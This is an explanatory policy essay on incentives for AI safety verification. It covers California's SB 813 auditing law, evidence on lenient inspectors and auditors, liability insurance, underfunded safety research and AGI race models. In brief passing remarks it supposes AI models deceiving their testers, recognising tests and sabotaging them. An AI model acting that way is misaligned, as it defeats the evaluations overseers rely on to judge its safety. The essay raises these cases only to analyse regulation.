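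The main reward for a voluntary audit is help in court, and California reduced this reward as it revised SB 813. The March 2025 version gave developers immunity from civil lawsuits over harm from certified models, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025). Another version, listed in the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), required courts to presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person could show otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit. Connecticut's certification also helps a company in court without protecting it completely. LawAI's essay describes SB 813 as having failed, but the bill has since become law.

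Because the reward is weaker, a developer can't escape responsibility by finding a lenient verifier, but it also has less reason to hire any verifier. Some developers may still want an audit to reassure customers or investors.

According to Mondaq, AB 1405 bars auditors from checking their own earlier work or taking on an audit if a financial interest would be likely to affect their judgement. They also can't assign anyone who, within the past 12 months, had major responsibility at the client for the subject being audited. Auditors must keep their reports for at least ten years, and each report must describe any problems and how to fix them. The bill's limits on personal and financial ties don't stop a developer from choosing the auditor it expects to be most lenient.

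On September 18, Governor Gavin Newsom signed Executive Order N-9-26, which moved some of the deadlines forward by about a year. The state now has until May 1, 2027 to publish the criteria for becoming an IVO. It also has until November 16, 2026 to recommend whether to place IVO staff inside frontier developers' offices, have IVOs check developers' safety frameworks and risk assessments, and create a government-verified "kill switch" for frontier models.

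The California system could make verifiers' methods more varied or more alike. Applicants can propose their own tests and measurements, so their methods may differ. But SB 813 also requires the state to align its criteria with existing audit standards where practical, to make audits more consistent and easier to compare. The state must try to accept audits that companies have already obtained under similar rules, which saves money but favours verifiers who use the usual methods.

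How similar developers become also depends on what verifiers compare them with. Illinois auditors will compare each developer with its own plan, so two developers with very different safety thresholds could both pass. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* supports a bill by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan that would go further by having the models themselves tested, much as cars are crash-tested. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, would help decide how much risk is acceptable. Such a standard would give developers a common limit but could still let verifiers use different tests.

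### Developers hiring their own referees

SB 813's ban on payments that depend on the result does little to answer LawAI's objection that verifiers would have a financial motive to be lenient. Even if a verifier charges the same fee whether a client passes or fails, a client who fails may go elsewhere next year. If the verifier has five clients of equal size, losing one costs it a fifth of its income. Frontier AI has so few developers that most verifiers would probably depend on a similarly small number of clients.

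Hadfield and Clark's answer is to threaten lenient verifiers with the loss of their licence, but this threat is weaker for rare catastrophes than for harms that a government can measure quickly. The government could also pay verifiers itself, as in Bova and colleagues' model. Verifiers would then depend less on developers' money, but developers could still favour lenient ones if they kept the right to choose their verifier.

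### Compulsory insurance as an alternative

LawAI would instead require developers to buy liability insurance. Being too lenient can win a verifier clients, but an insurer that is too lenient has to pay for the damage. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 billion in insured damage. An insurer would need to charge at least $100 million a year to cover this. If better safeguards halved the risk, the developer could save about $50 million a year. The insurer would have good reason to check that the safeguards worked, because it would lose money if it gave the discount by mistake.

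Insurers have sometimes reduced risk in this way. Trout, Dattani and Kvist, in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, describe the Philadelphia Contributionship, which Benjamin Franklin founded in 1752 as America's first mutual fire insurer. It encouraged people to build in brick, spread knowledge about preventing fires, and improved firefighting equipment. But fires were common enough for an insurer to learn which precautions worked, whereas insurers of frontier AI would have almost no catastrophes to learn from.

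CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that insurers can't see which models their customers use, how those customers control them, or whether the claimed safeguards exist. It adds that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to check customers' security well enough to improve it.

This is a serious problem for insurance, but it may be easier to solve for frontier developers than for the thousands of businesses that use AI. There are only a handful of frontier developers, and the law could require them to give their insurers access to models and test results. The insurers would need experts to examine this material, and might hire the same firms that developers would otherwise hire as verifiers. That could still be an improvement, because the verifiers would be working for a company that loses money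 when their checks are too lenient.

In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier*, Weil and Arnold (2025) point out that insurance is unlikely to work without liability. An insurer pays only when its customer would otherwise have to, so if the law doesn't hold developers responsible for a type of harm, neither they nor their insurers have a financial reason to prevent it. The immunity in the early version of SB 813 would have weakened insurance for the same reason.

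Very large disasters are another difficulty. An insurer with $2 billion can't pay a $10 billion claim, so it has less reason to care about the part it can't pay. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* discusses catastrophe bonds, which partly solve this problem by setting the money aside in advance. Investors provide the money in return for regular payments from the developer, and they lose some or all of it if a specified AI disaster happens. A government could require a minimum amount of this cover before licensing a frontier developer.

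Trout (2024) proposes requiring large developers to buy government insurance against AI disasters, at premiums based on each developer's risk. Without private insurers, the government could influence developers' incentives directly, but it would also have to assess each developer's risk itself. Trout acknowledges that the financial case for the scheme doesn't apply to existential risks, because governments couldn't pay for those either.

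Insurance could also make safety practices more alike. An insurer with little data on accidents may rely on a checklist of familiar safeguards, which would give developers a reason to adopt whatever is on it. A developer with an unusual but better safeguard might pay the full premium until it persuaded an insurer that the safeguard worked.

### Who would pay for research that verifiers can share?

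Verifiers need better ways to test models, and much of the research behind those tests would be useful to every verifier. Hadfield and Clark hope the chance to win clients will attract investors to this research. They want at least some red-teaming, and some of the work of training models to behave well, to move from developers to independent regulators. This would give government more influence over it, but total research might not increase if developers cut their own spending by the same amount.

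Competition also gives verifiers a reason to keep their discoveries secret. Suppose a new test costs $10 million to develop and would be worth $4 million to each of five verifiers. Together they would gain $20 million, but none would spend $10 million alone to gain $4 million. A verifier might still develop the test if it could keep it secret and win enough clients from its rivals. The other four would then go without it or pay to develop something similar.

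SB 813 does little to change this. It doesn't create a research fund. IVOs have to send the state and the legislature a yearly summary of their methods, which could help good ideas spread, but they can remove trade secrets from it. The law also sets up working groups of safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies to identify standards and advise on criteria, but it doesn't give them money for experiments.

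Bova and colleagues propose vigilant incentives, which would use public money to make it worthwhile for regulators to invest in better tools. Each regulator would still own the tools it developed and could receive the payments without sharing them.

Insurers have a somewhat better reason to share research. An insurer that covers several developers gains when any of them has fewer accidents, so it has reason to pay for research and give the results to all its customers. It has less reason to help developers that use a rival insurer. A mutual insurer that covered every frontier developer would avoid this problem, but it would end competition between insurers. If verifiers or insurers keep competing, shared research will probably need separate funding, such as a levy on developers.

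## What happened where inspectors, auditors and raters competed for clients?

Private verifiers of frontier AI would have to judge companies that could switch to another verifier. Car inspectors, pollution auditors and credit rating agencies have done this for decades, and researchers have measured how lenient it makes them. The evidence mostly supports the critics, who expect verifiers to be lenient with their clients, but in some cases competition did no harm or even helped.

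### More rivals and more passes

New York State licenses private businesses, such as repair shops, petrol stations and car dealers, to test vehicle emissions. The state fixes the price of a test at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so these businesses can't compete by charging less. Drivers want to pass, and a business that keeps them happy may win repair work worth far more than the test. Drivers who failed were 11% less likely to return to the same business the next year.

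Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (*Customer-Driven Misconduct*, 2013) studied 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 stations from 2007 to 2010. They counted each station's rivals within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks, and compared pass rates after adjusting for each vehicle's make, model, age, mileage and neighbourhood. Each extra rival was associated with a pass rate about 0.09 percentage points higher. Because only 7% of vehicles fail, this means that a station with one more rival passes about one in every 80 vehicles it would otherwise fail. They estimate that stations would have failed at least 39,000 more vehicles over the four years if none had had a rival within that distance.

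Bennett and colleagues looked for patterns that cheating would produce, because higher pass rates alone don't prove it. A mechanic can hide a fault by erasing the codes stored in the car's computer, but some of the computer's self-checks then show as incomplete until someone has driven the car for a while. The rules allowed two incomplete checks on cars from 1996 to 2000 and only one on newer cars, so hiding a fault this way was easier with the older cars. Each extra rival was associated with a 0.25-point rise in the pass rate for the older cars and almost no change for the newer ones.

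Stations in their first year responded to rivals about four times as strongly as established ones. These new stations had few regular customers and couldn't attract more by cutting prices. Competition had no significant effect on the pass rates of luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch stations.

Bennett and colleagues also looked at 442 stations that test only their owners' vehicles, such as a city's police cars, and so have no customers to lose. These fleet stations were not more lenient when more stations were nearby, which suggests that competition explains the leniency elsewhere. But their pass rates were about 0.8 points lower for each extra station nearby, perhaps because fleet vehicles in crowded areas are in worse condition. This suggests that competition isn't the only relevant difference between crowded and quiet areas. Bennett and colleagues accept that their results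 can't definitively establish cause.

Ordinary drivers chose and paid their inspection station however many competitors it had. The New York study therefore estimates the effect of extra competition when clients already choose their inspector. It can't show what would happen if clients didn't choose.

### Taking the choice away from the client

A field experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, tested that. Since 1996 the state's most polluting plants have needed a yearly audit. Each plant hires and pays a certified auditor, who visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the state regulator. The system already had safeguards. For example, an audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its certificate for filing false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit that would typically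 have cost around 40,000 to do properly, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to try a different system in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half the plants, chosen at random, kept the old system. The others had four changes:

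- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, so the plant couldn't look for a lenient one or dismiss one that reported bad news.
- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per plant from a central pool. This was enough to pay for real measurements and leave a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.
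- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings were closest to the repeat checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter earned 40,000, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), but 59% of the repeat readings were over it. The auditors seem to have invented numbers low enough to pass but not low enough to attract attention.

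| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
| Auditors' particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat particulate readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |

Audit firms that worked under both systems at once were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at plants under the new system. The change in reporting therefore did not come only from the new system attracting more honest auditors.

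Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants under the old system, or about a fifth of the typical spread in readings. Part of this difference comes from a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and limiting the influence of the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Water pollution fell clearly, but air pollution did not change significantly.

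Nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the limit hardly rose. This fits how the regulator punishes violations. When it found pollution at more than ten times the limit, over 70% of its actions were threats of closure or orders to cut off the plant's electricity. For plants less than 50% over the limit, below 10% of its actions were.

The trial can't show which of the four changes produced the results, because every plant under the new system got all of them. Dividing the 473 plants into enough groups to test each change would have made the groups too small. The changes may also depend on one another. Without repeat checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still invent the readings. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still help auditors win clients, even with central payment.

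Paying auditors for accuracy probably helped. Under the new system, reported pollution fell during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second, when the bonuses began. It didn't jump under the old system. But this part of the evidence isn't experimental. The researchers had also applied the accuracy formula to each auditor's first-year readings to show how it worked, and seeing the result alone might have made some auditors more careful.

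Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought $7,300 in benefits from cleaner air and water, but they call these numbers far from definitive.

### When another rating agency grows

The Gujarat trial ended competition for clients and payment by clients at the same time. Credit ratings come closer to isolating the effect of competition, because bond issuers kept paying for their ratings while a third agency, Fitch, grew. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) had long dominated the business. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007.

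In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) used differences in Fitch's growth across industries to study corporate bond ratings from the mid-1990s to 2006. They allowed for lasting differences between industries and for changes that affected all industries in a given year. When Fitch's share of an industry was higher, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings, and those ratings were less closely related to the returns investors demanded on the bonds.

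The ratings also became worse at predicting default. In one estimate, when Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as safer investments. When Fitch's share was high, they were only 2.2 times as likely.

Shopping around for the best rating doesn't easily explain this. Moody's and S&P rated almost every corporate bond sold publicly in the United States, even if the company refused to pay, so a company couldn't suppress a bad rating from either. Becker and Milbourn think competition weakened the agencies' reason to protect their reputations. An agency that rates accurately gives up some favour with clients now in return for profitable business later, and that later business is worth less if a strong rival will take some of it. Mistakes also take a long time to show, because agencies rate many bonds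 ten or even twenty years before the debt is due.

The finding is disputed. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, re-examined the effect of Fitch's market share and found no evidence that it inflated ratings. Fitch may have grown fastest in industries that were changing in other ways. Becker and Milbourn had looked for such changes and found, for example, that companies' accounts predicted default just as well where Fitch had a large market share. But Fitch's growth was not randomly assigned, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence from Gujarat.

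Competition has improved judgements in two related markets that Becker and Milbourn mention. A study by Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips found that insurers' ratings became more informative when S&P began to compete with A.M. Best. This may be because financially strong insurers want to stand out from weaker ones, and a good grade from a strict rater helps them do so. The result depends on a particular model of what each insurer's rating should have been, and adding a second rater may have a different effect from adding a third.

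Hong and Kacperczyk studied the other case, stock analysts, and found that competition had positive effects. Analysts earn their income indirectly from the investors who use their recommendations, not from the companies they assess. They also make short-term predictions, so investors soon learn who was right.

### Leniency without a choice of inspector

Inspectors can be lenient even when the client can't choose between them. State and federal supervisors take turns examining American banks that have a state charter. The federal supervisor is either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The schedule is fixed in advance, so a bank can't wait for the easier examiner. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used this rotation to compare how the two kinds of supervisor rated the same banks under the same rules.

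American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?* reports that the sample covered state banks with assets below $10 billion from 1996 to 2010. It excluded banks with the two worst grades on supervisors' five-point scale, but Amit Seru, one of the researchers, said that including them did not change the result.

The published version of *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014) found that federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did. State supervisors partly reversed these downgrades by upgrading banks more often. The 2012 working paper also found that banks reported more bad loans and held more capital under federal supervision. Bank failures were more common in the more lenient states.

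Federal examiners could have been too harsh, so the difference in downgrades alone doesn't show which supervisor was right. The higher failure rate suggests that some states were too lenient, although weak local economies might explain part of it.

CSBS (2018), the association of state bank supervisors, rejects the study's conclusions. It argues that the clearest inconsistency was in the treatment of the largest federally chartered banks, and that federal efforts to rescue them make it hard to believe that state supervisors were the ones too close to the industry. This is a fair criticism of federal supervision, but it doesn't explain why two examiners judged the same small bank differently. CSBS also acknowledges that it lacked the data to challenge the study's methods.

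The researchers concluded that state and federal supervisors weighed the local economy differently and, to some extent, had different resources. They found no support for the theory that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks. Public supervisors can therefore be lenient for reasons that have little to do with winning clients. Competition may still play some part, because a bank that dislikes its state supervisor can apply for a national charter, which would end the state's supervision.

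### Competition or the client's money?

A client has the most power over the result of an inspection when it pays for the inspection, chooses the inspector, and has plenty of alternatives. Paying gives it little power if the inspection is compulsory and there is only one inspector, because it can't take its money elsewhere. Having many inspectors also gives it little power if a regulator assigns them at random.

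New York's stations were more lenient where drivers had more stations to choose from. Gujarat still had dozens of audit firms during the trial, but under the new system they no longer depended on the plants for work. Having many firms was therefore not enough to make them lenient. The trial did not separate how much of the improvement came from ending the plants' choice of auditor and how much came from the checks and bonuses.

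Strobl and Xia, cited by Duflo and colleagues, provide more direct evidence on payment. They compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies seemed to have more business at stake.

Clients don't always reward leniency, though. Even under Gujarat's old system, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more. An AI developer might likewise pay extra for a strict verifier if its customers or insurers trusted the result, but it would have no reason to if it only needed a certificate.

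### Did competition produce different methods?

Hadfield and Clark expect competing private regulators to invent new methods of oversight. The four markets aren't a fair test of this, because New York and Gujarat prescribed how to take the measurements, American bank supervisors apply the same rules, and Becker and Milbourn studied the quality of ratings rather than how the agencies produced them.

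New York's stations adopted new techniques for cheating. Besides erasing fault codes, a station could plug the testing equipment into a healthy car of the same make and model. Competition mainly reduced the share of strict stations. Among stations that never had a rival nearby, 10.9% were in the strictest tenth, compared with 9.1% of the others. The difference at the lenient end was smaller and not statistically significant.

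Similar audit results can be misleading, as they were in Gujarat. Under the old system, auditors' particulate readings varied much less than the actual pollution, because so many auditors reported a number just below the limit. The readings varied more once auditors reported more honestly, even though the official measurement method stayed the same. If several AI verifiers gave every developer a similar pass, a regulator would need to know whether the developers were equally safe or the verifiers were equally lenient.

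### A second inspector for AI

A second auditor can check a pollution reading by measuring again, and some parts of an AI audit can be checked the same way. A second verifier could repeat a hacking test on the same saved version of a model, or check the developer's records to see whether a safeguard was switched on. The two results might even be easier to compare than in Gujarat, since a plant's emissions change from week to week while a saved model stays the same. The model's answers can still vary between runs, so both verifiers would need to run the test enough times to account for that.

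A repeat check only shows whether the first verifier reported the test correctly. Two verifiers could run the same inadequate test, get the same score, and both miss a dangerous ability.

Paying AI verifiers for accuracy could make their methods more alike. Gujarat's auditors and the engineering colleges used the same standard procedures, so agreement between them was a good sign of accuracy. If AI verifiers earned bonuses for agreeing with a second verifier, they would have a reason to use the same methods. A verifier whose unusual test found a problem the others had missed might lose money. A regulator could avoid this by limiting the bonuses to results that anyone can reproduce and letting verifiers report other findings without a penalty.

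The risk of a rare catastrophe is much harder to check. Suppose one verifier says that a developer has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and another says 1%. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is about 99% if the first is right and about 90% if the second is. Ten years without one would therefore be very weak evidence about which verifier to trust. Researchers could compare credit ratings with defaults, and supervisors' leniency with bank failures, because defaults and bank failures happen often enough to count.

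A government could randomly assign verifiers to frontier AI developers and pay them centrally, since neither step requires anyone to know the true risk. California's new law instead lets a developer that wants an audit choose and pay its verifier. With only a few developers and verifiers, assignment would be less random than in Gujarat, and a new verifier would need time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments when an auditor has to learn a complicated business. A verifier could then serve one developer for several years, and the developer couldn't dismiss it.

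But Duflo and colleagues never tested assigning auditors and paying them centrally without also rechecking their work, and they doubted that higher pay alone would have done much. If nobody can check the most important part of an AI audit, a verifier with a guaranteed client and fee may have little reason to do that part well. Even an honest report that an AI model is dangerous may change little if the developer can release the model anyway. In Gujarat, the plants that cut their pollution were mostly those with reason to fear closure.

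## Why might competing developers do too little safety research?

Even an honest verifier can only use tests that someone has invented, and developers can only install safeguards that someone knows how to build. Economists have long expected competing companies to spend too little on the research that produces these tests and safeguards. In 1959 Richard Nelson argued that private markets spend too little on basic science because much of the benefit goes to people who didn't pay for it. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, made a similar argument about invention in general.

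### Why knowledge is hard to sell

A research finding can cost a lot to produce and almost nothing to share. Once it exists, everyone who could use it should have it for free, but if it is free, nobody earns money by producing it. If the producer charges for it, some people who would have benefited go without.

Selling a finding is also difficult. Buyers can't tell what it is worth until they know what it is, and by then they have it without paying. The first buyer can end the seller's monopoly by copying the finding cheaply. Using a finding in a product reveals part of it, and employees who change jobs take it with them.

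Patents protect discoveries only partly. Arrow imagines someone who discovers, after elaborate tests, that a certain metal resists heat. The law might make people pay to use that metal for that purpose, but it could hardly make another inventor pay for getting the idea to test similar metals. A safety finding may be even harder to protect. If one developer discovers that a common training method leads models to deceive their testers, its rivals can stop using the method without paying for the discovery.

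Arrow adds that companies avoid research because it is risky. Insuring them against failure would weaken their incentive to succeed, although a large corporation with many small projects can absorb a few failures. Frontier developers can probably absorb the failure of most safety projects, so the difficulty of selling the results seems to matter more for them.

Arrow's "downward bias" applies to all research, including research that makes AI models more capable. Capability findings also leak to rivals, but a company can use its own in its next product and earn money before rivals catch up. Companies often earn less this way from safety findings, because many of the people those findings protect aren't customers.

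### A $100 million project

Suppose a safety project costs $100 million. Its results would save each of five developers $40 million and be worth $300 million to the public. The total benefit would be $500 million, five times the cost. But a developer that paid for the project alone would lose $60 million, so no developer funds it alone.

Together the five developers would save $200 million, so they could each pay $20 million of the cost and come out $20 million ahead. But a developer does even better if the others pay. If four of them paid $25 million each, the fifth would save $40 million without paying anything.

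Free riding wouldn't necessarily stop the project, though. Three developers could pay $33.3 million each and still gain $6.7 million each. If one pulled out, the other two would have to pay $50 million each to save $40 million each, so the project would collapse and all three would lose their gain. This gives the three a reason to stick together. But each developer would rather be one of the two that pay nothing, so they could spend a long time waiting for others to volunteer.

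Cooperating also doesn't make developers count the benefit to the public. If the project cost $250 million, its value to society would still be twice its cost, but the five developers would together save only $200 million and would turn it down.

Changing the details can make the project more or less attractive to a single developer. The extra amounts in this table are invented.

| Version of the project | Gain to a developer that pays alone | Does it pay $100 million? |
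|---|---|---|
| Original | $40 million | No |
| Publishing helps rivals win customers, costing the developer $5 million per rival | $20 million | No |
| The developer keeps the results secret and gains a $30 million advantage over rivals | $70 million | No |
| The work also improves the developer's product, which earns another $70 million | $110 million | Yes |
| The developer needs the results to get a licence for a model that would earn $1 billion | $1,040 million | Yes |

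Keeping the results secret gives the developer more reason to fund the project, but it makes the project less valuable to everyone else. If the public's benefit depends on how many developers use the results, keeping them inside one company could cut that benefit from $300 million to $60 million.

The licence has a different drawback. If each developer must produce its own evidence, all five may run the same project, spending $500 million in total to learn what they could have learned for $100 million. Safety spending would look high, but four-fifths of it would be duplication. A regulator could avoid this by accepting shared evidence when it concerns a method rather than a particular model.

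### Racing to be first

The example treats safety research as an ordinary investment. But developers racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks, also have to consider the time and resources that safety research takes away from the race. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum*, the likely result is that every company invests less in safety than it would prefer and none gains much ground on the others.

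Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) analyse such a race mathematically in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises its chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk that its AGI causes a catastrophe for everyone. The first firm to reach AGI gains a great deal if no catastrophe follows.

In the model, when more firms divide the same total resources, they devote a larger share to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. Once the number of firms passes a critical level, reaching AGI first is, on average, bad even for the winner. Firms continue to race anyway because, Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), others are racing and a catastrophe would affect them whether or not they took part.

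A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose that reaching AGI safely is worth 100 to the winner, that a catastrophe costs every firm 200, and that whoever builds AGI has a 40% chance of causing one. The winner's expected payoff is

0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20

A firm without rivals wouldn't build AGI on these terms. But if a rival is going to build it anyway, a firm that stays out still faces a 40% chance of losing 200, which gives it an expected payoff of −80. Joining with an even chance of winning raises that to −50, halfway between −20 for winning and −80 for losing, so the firm joins.

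The size of the catastrophe doesn't affect this choice. The risk is 40% either way, so joining is better by 30 whether the loss from a catastrophe is 200 or 2,000. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds the same in its model of an AGI race, where the shared loss cancels out when a competitor compares its options. The loss does matter when a firm decides how safe to make its own system, because that decision changes the risk if the firm wins.

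In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, giving every firm more money or computing power always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on how many firms are competing. When there are fewer firms than the critical number, the extra resources can lower the risk of catastrophe, because firms put some of them into safety. The risk rises when there are more firms than that. This is probably because firms with few competitors expect winning to be worthwhile and want to protect the prize, while firms with many mostly want to avoid losing to someone else. Limiting developers' computing power could therefore increase the risk in an industry with very few of them, but nobody knows the real critical number.

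In the model, a firm's safety spending makes only its own AGI safer, so the model doesn't explain why firms would fund too little shared research. A developer in such a race could even have a selfish reason to publish safety research that it has already done. If it gave its rival a finished method that cut the rival's risk from 40% to 30%, it would avoid an expected loss of 20 whenever the rival won. With an even chance of that, giving the method away is worth 10, unless the rival uses the savings to go faster.

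### Are two rivals worse than five?

In an earlier paper, *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), Polborn, one of the three economists, reached a different conclusion about the number of competitors. In his model, each competitor decides how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger in the contest, and the risk of catastrophe depends only on the competitor with the loosest restrictions.

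A competitor that is stricter than the loosest one can relax its restrictions and improve its chance of winning without adding to the risk. Everyone therefore ends up with the same restrictions, even if some fear a catastrophe much more than others, and the most reckless competitor determines how strict those restrictions can be. This is another way competition could make safety practices alike without regulation, possibly at a dangerous level.

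Once everyone is level, loosening the restrictions a little raises a competitor's chance of winning by an amount proportional to

(N − 1) / N²

where N is the number of competitors. This is 0.25 with two competitors and 0.16 with five. With more rivals, a small advantage is less likely to decide who wins, so Polborn concludes that two competitors are the most dangerous number.

The claim that more developers mean less safety is plausible, but it depends a lot on what developers want and how many resources safety uses. Having more competitors also gives each one less to lose, because each was less likely to win anyway. Polborn's formula implies that three competitors are more dangerous than two if the most reckless one values winning more than it fears a catastrophe, and that two can be more dangerous than three only if it values winning less. Restrictions also use no resources directly in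 Polborn's model, whereas safety uses up scarce resources in the 2026 model.

### Waiting for a rival to find out

Developers also learn about safety by releasing a product and seeing what goes wrong, and this knowledge spreads to rivals. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can each release an AI system now or test it privately and perhaps release it later. Releasing a system reveals whether it is safe. If the two systems are similar, the other firm also learns a lot about the safety of its own.

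When being first brings a large advantage, two competing developers may both release too early, even though they would earn more in total by waiting. But when private tests are unreliable and a release would be very informative, each may hold back and let the other take the risk. Both could then learn too little, because neither wants to run an experiment that its rival can learn from without taking the same risk.

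Developers are more likely to rush to release when their systems are similar. A firm whose system proves safe will then probably face a rival whose system is also safe, so it has more to gain by winning customers first. If competition or regulation makes developers' methods more alike, it could also reduce the time they spend testing. Choi and colleagues model release timing rather than research budgets, but careful testing is one of the main things a developer gives up by releasing early.

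### Rewarding what can be measured

A regulator could respond by requiring more safety work, but it can only require work it can check. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, explain why that can be a problem. They show that an employer may do best to pay a fixed wage even when it can measure output well and workers respond strongly to bonuses.

Most jobs involve several tasks, and some are much easier to measure than others. A teacher who earns a bonus for test scores has a reason to spend more time preparing students for the test and less time encouraging curiosity or clear thinking, which the test doesn't cover. The larger the bonus, the more the teacher loses by spending an hour on anything else. A school that pays a fixed wage gives up the extra effort on the test to protect the other work.

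Compliance testing is easier to measure than open-ended research. A regulator or auditor can check whether a developer ran a required test, met the deadline and recorded the result. With open-ended research, nobody can say in advance what it should find, and years may pass before anyone knows whether it was useful.

Suppose a developer has 100 safety researchers, with 50 on testing and 50 on open-ended research. If a new law requires testing that takes 70 people, open-ended research falls to 30 people unless the developer can hire 20 more testers. The harm therefore depends on whether the two kinds of work compete for the same people, computing power and attention from managers. They probably do to some extent, because few people have the skills for either.

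The developer must also have been willing to do open-ended research in the first place. A company that did none has none to cut, so a testing requirement would be a clear improvement at that company. The danger of such cuts is greatest at the companies that already do the most voluntary research.

Safety research and the work of meeting regulatory requirements sometimes help each other. A developer that has to show whether its model would sabotage a test may need to research how models recognise tests. A requirement is more likely to lead to such research if developers must provide convincing evidence about a danger than if they must run a set list of tests.

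Unlike the employer in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a government can't put developers on a fixed wage, and without any requirement they might neglect testing as well. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites a growing number of stories about leading companies rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model also implies that easily measured and hard-to-measure tasks should go to different people. For AI safety, that would mean keeping testing mandatory while giving open-ended research its own staff and budget.

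### When a weak safety rule backfires

A rule can also reduce safety work by letting one company leave it to another. Laufer and colleagues model a developer that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use, such as health care. The developer first chooses how much to invest in safety and performance. The specialist can then add more of each, and the two share the revenue.

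In the basic example, the companies split the revenue equally. Each unit of safety in the finished product earns one unit of revenue, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Performance works the same way and is left out here. The results below come from solving this example under different rules.

| Minimum safety required | Safety from the developer | Safety added by the specialist | Total |
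|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 in the finished product | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 in the finished product | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.6 in the finished product | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 from the developer and 1.0 in the finished product | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Without a rule, the developer earns half of 0.5 from safety and spends 0.25², which leaves 0.1875. If a rule requires the specialist to bring the product up to at least 0.4, the developer can spend nothing on safety and still earn half of 0.4, or 0.20. That is slightly more, so the developer leaves all the work to the specialist, who does just enough to comply. Total safety falls from 0.50 to 0.40, even though the companies were already exceeding the required level before the rule.

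A minimum of 0.3 is too low to tempt the developer, because half of 0.3 is less than 0.1875. A minimum of 0.6 still lets the developer do nothing, but it raises total safety because it is higher than the level the companies reached on their own. The last rule doubles safety and makes both companies better off, since each gets 0.25 from safety instead of 0.1875. Neither would have invested that much voluntarily, because each pays the full cost of the safety it adds but receives only half the revenue. The rule assures each company that the other will contribute.

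Laufer and colleagues prove that at least one weak rule will backfire in this way under fairly broad conditions. The conditions are that costs rise with the square of investment, and that both companies invest in both safety and performance when there is no rule. The second condition holds unless improving either safety or performance makes the other much more expensive. Letting the companies bargain over how to split the revenue doesn't remove the problem.

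But a minimum can backfire in the model only if it applies to the specialist, either alone or together with a minimum for the developer. The result is therefore not an argument against laws like SB 53, which regulate frontier developers. It is a better argument against regulating only the hospitals, banks and law firms that use AI, because each might have to repeat safety work that the developer could have done once for all of them.

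The model also has only one general-purpose developer, so it leaves out competition between such developers. A hospital that must meet a safety standard would prefer a system that already comes close to meeting it. If the hospital could choose among several developers, one that cut its safety work to zero might lose the sale. Competition could therefore weaken the backfiring effect, as long as customers could tell which system was safer.

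### What gives developers a reason to pay

A single developer needs another $60 million in private benefits before it will pay for the $100 million project in its original form. Several forces could provide part of that $60 million, but they encourage different kinds of research.

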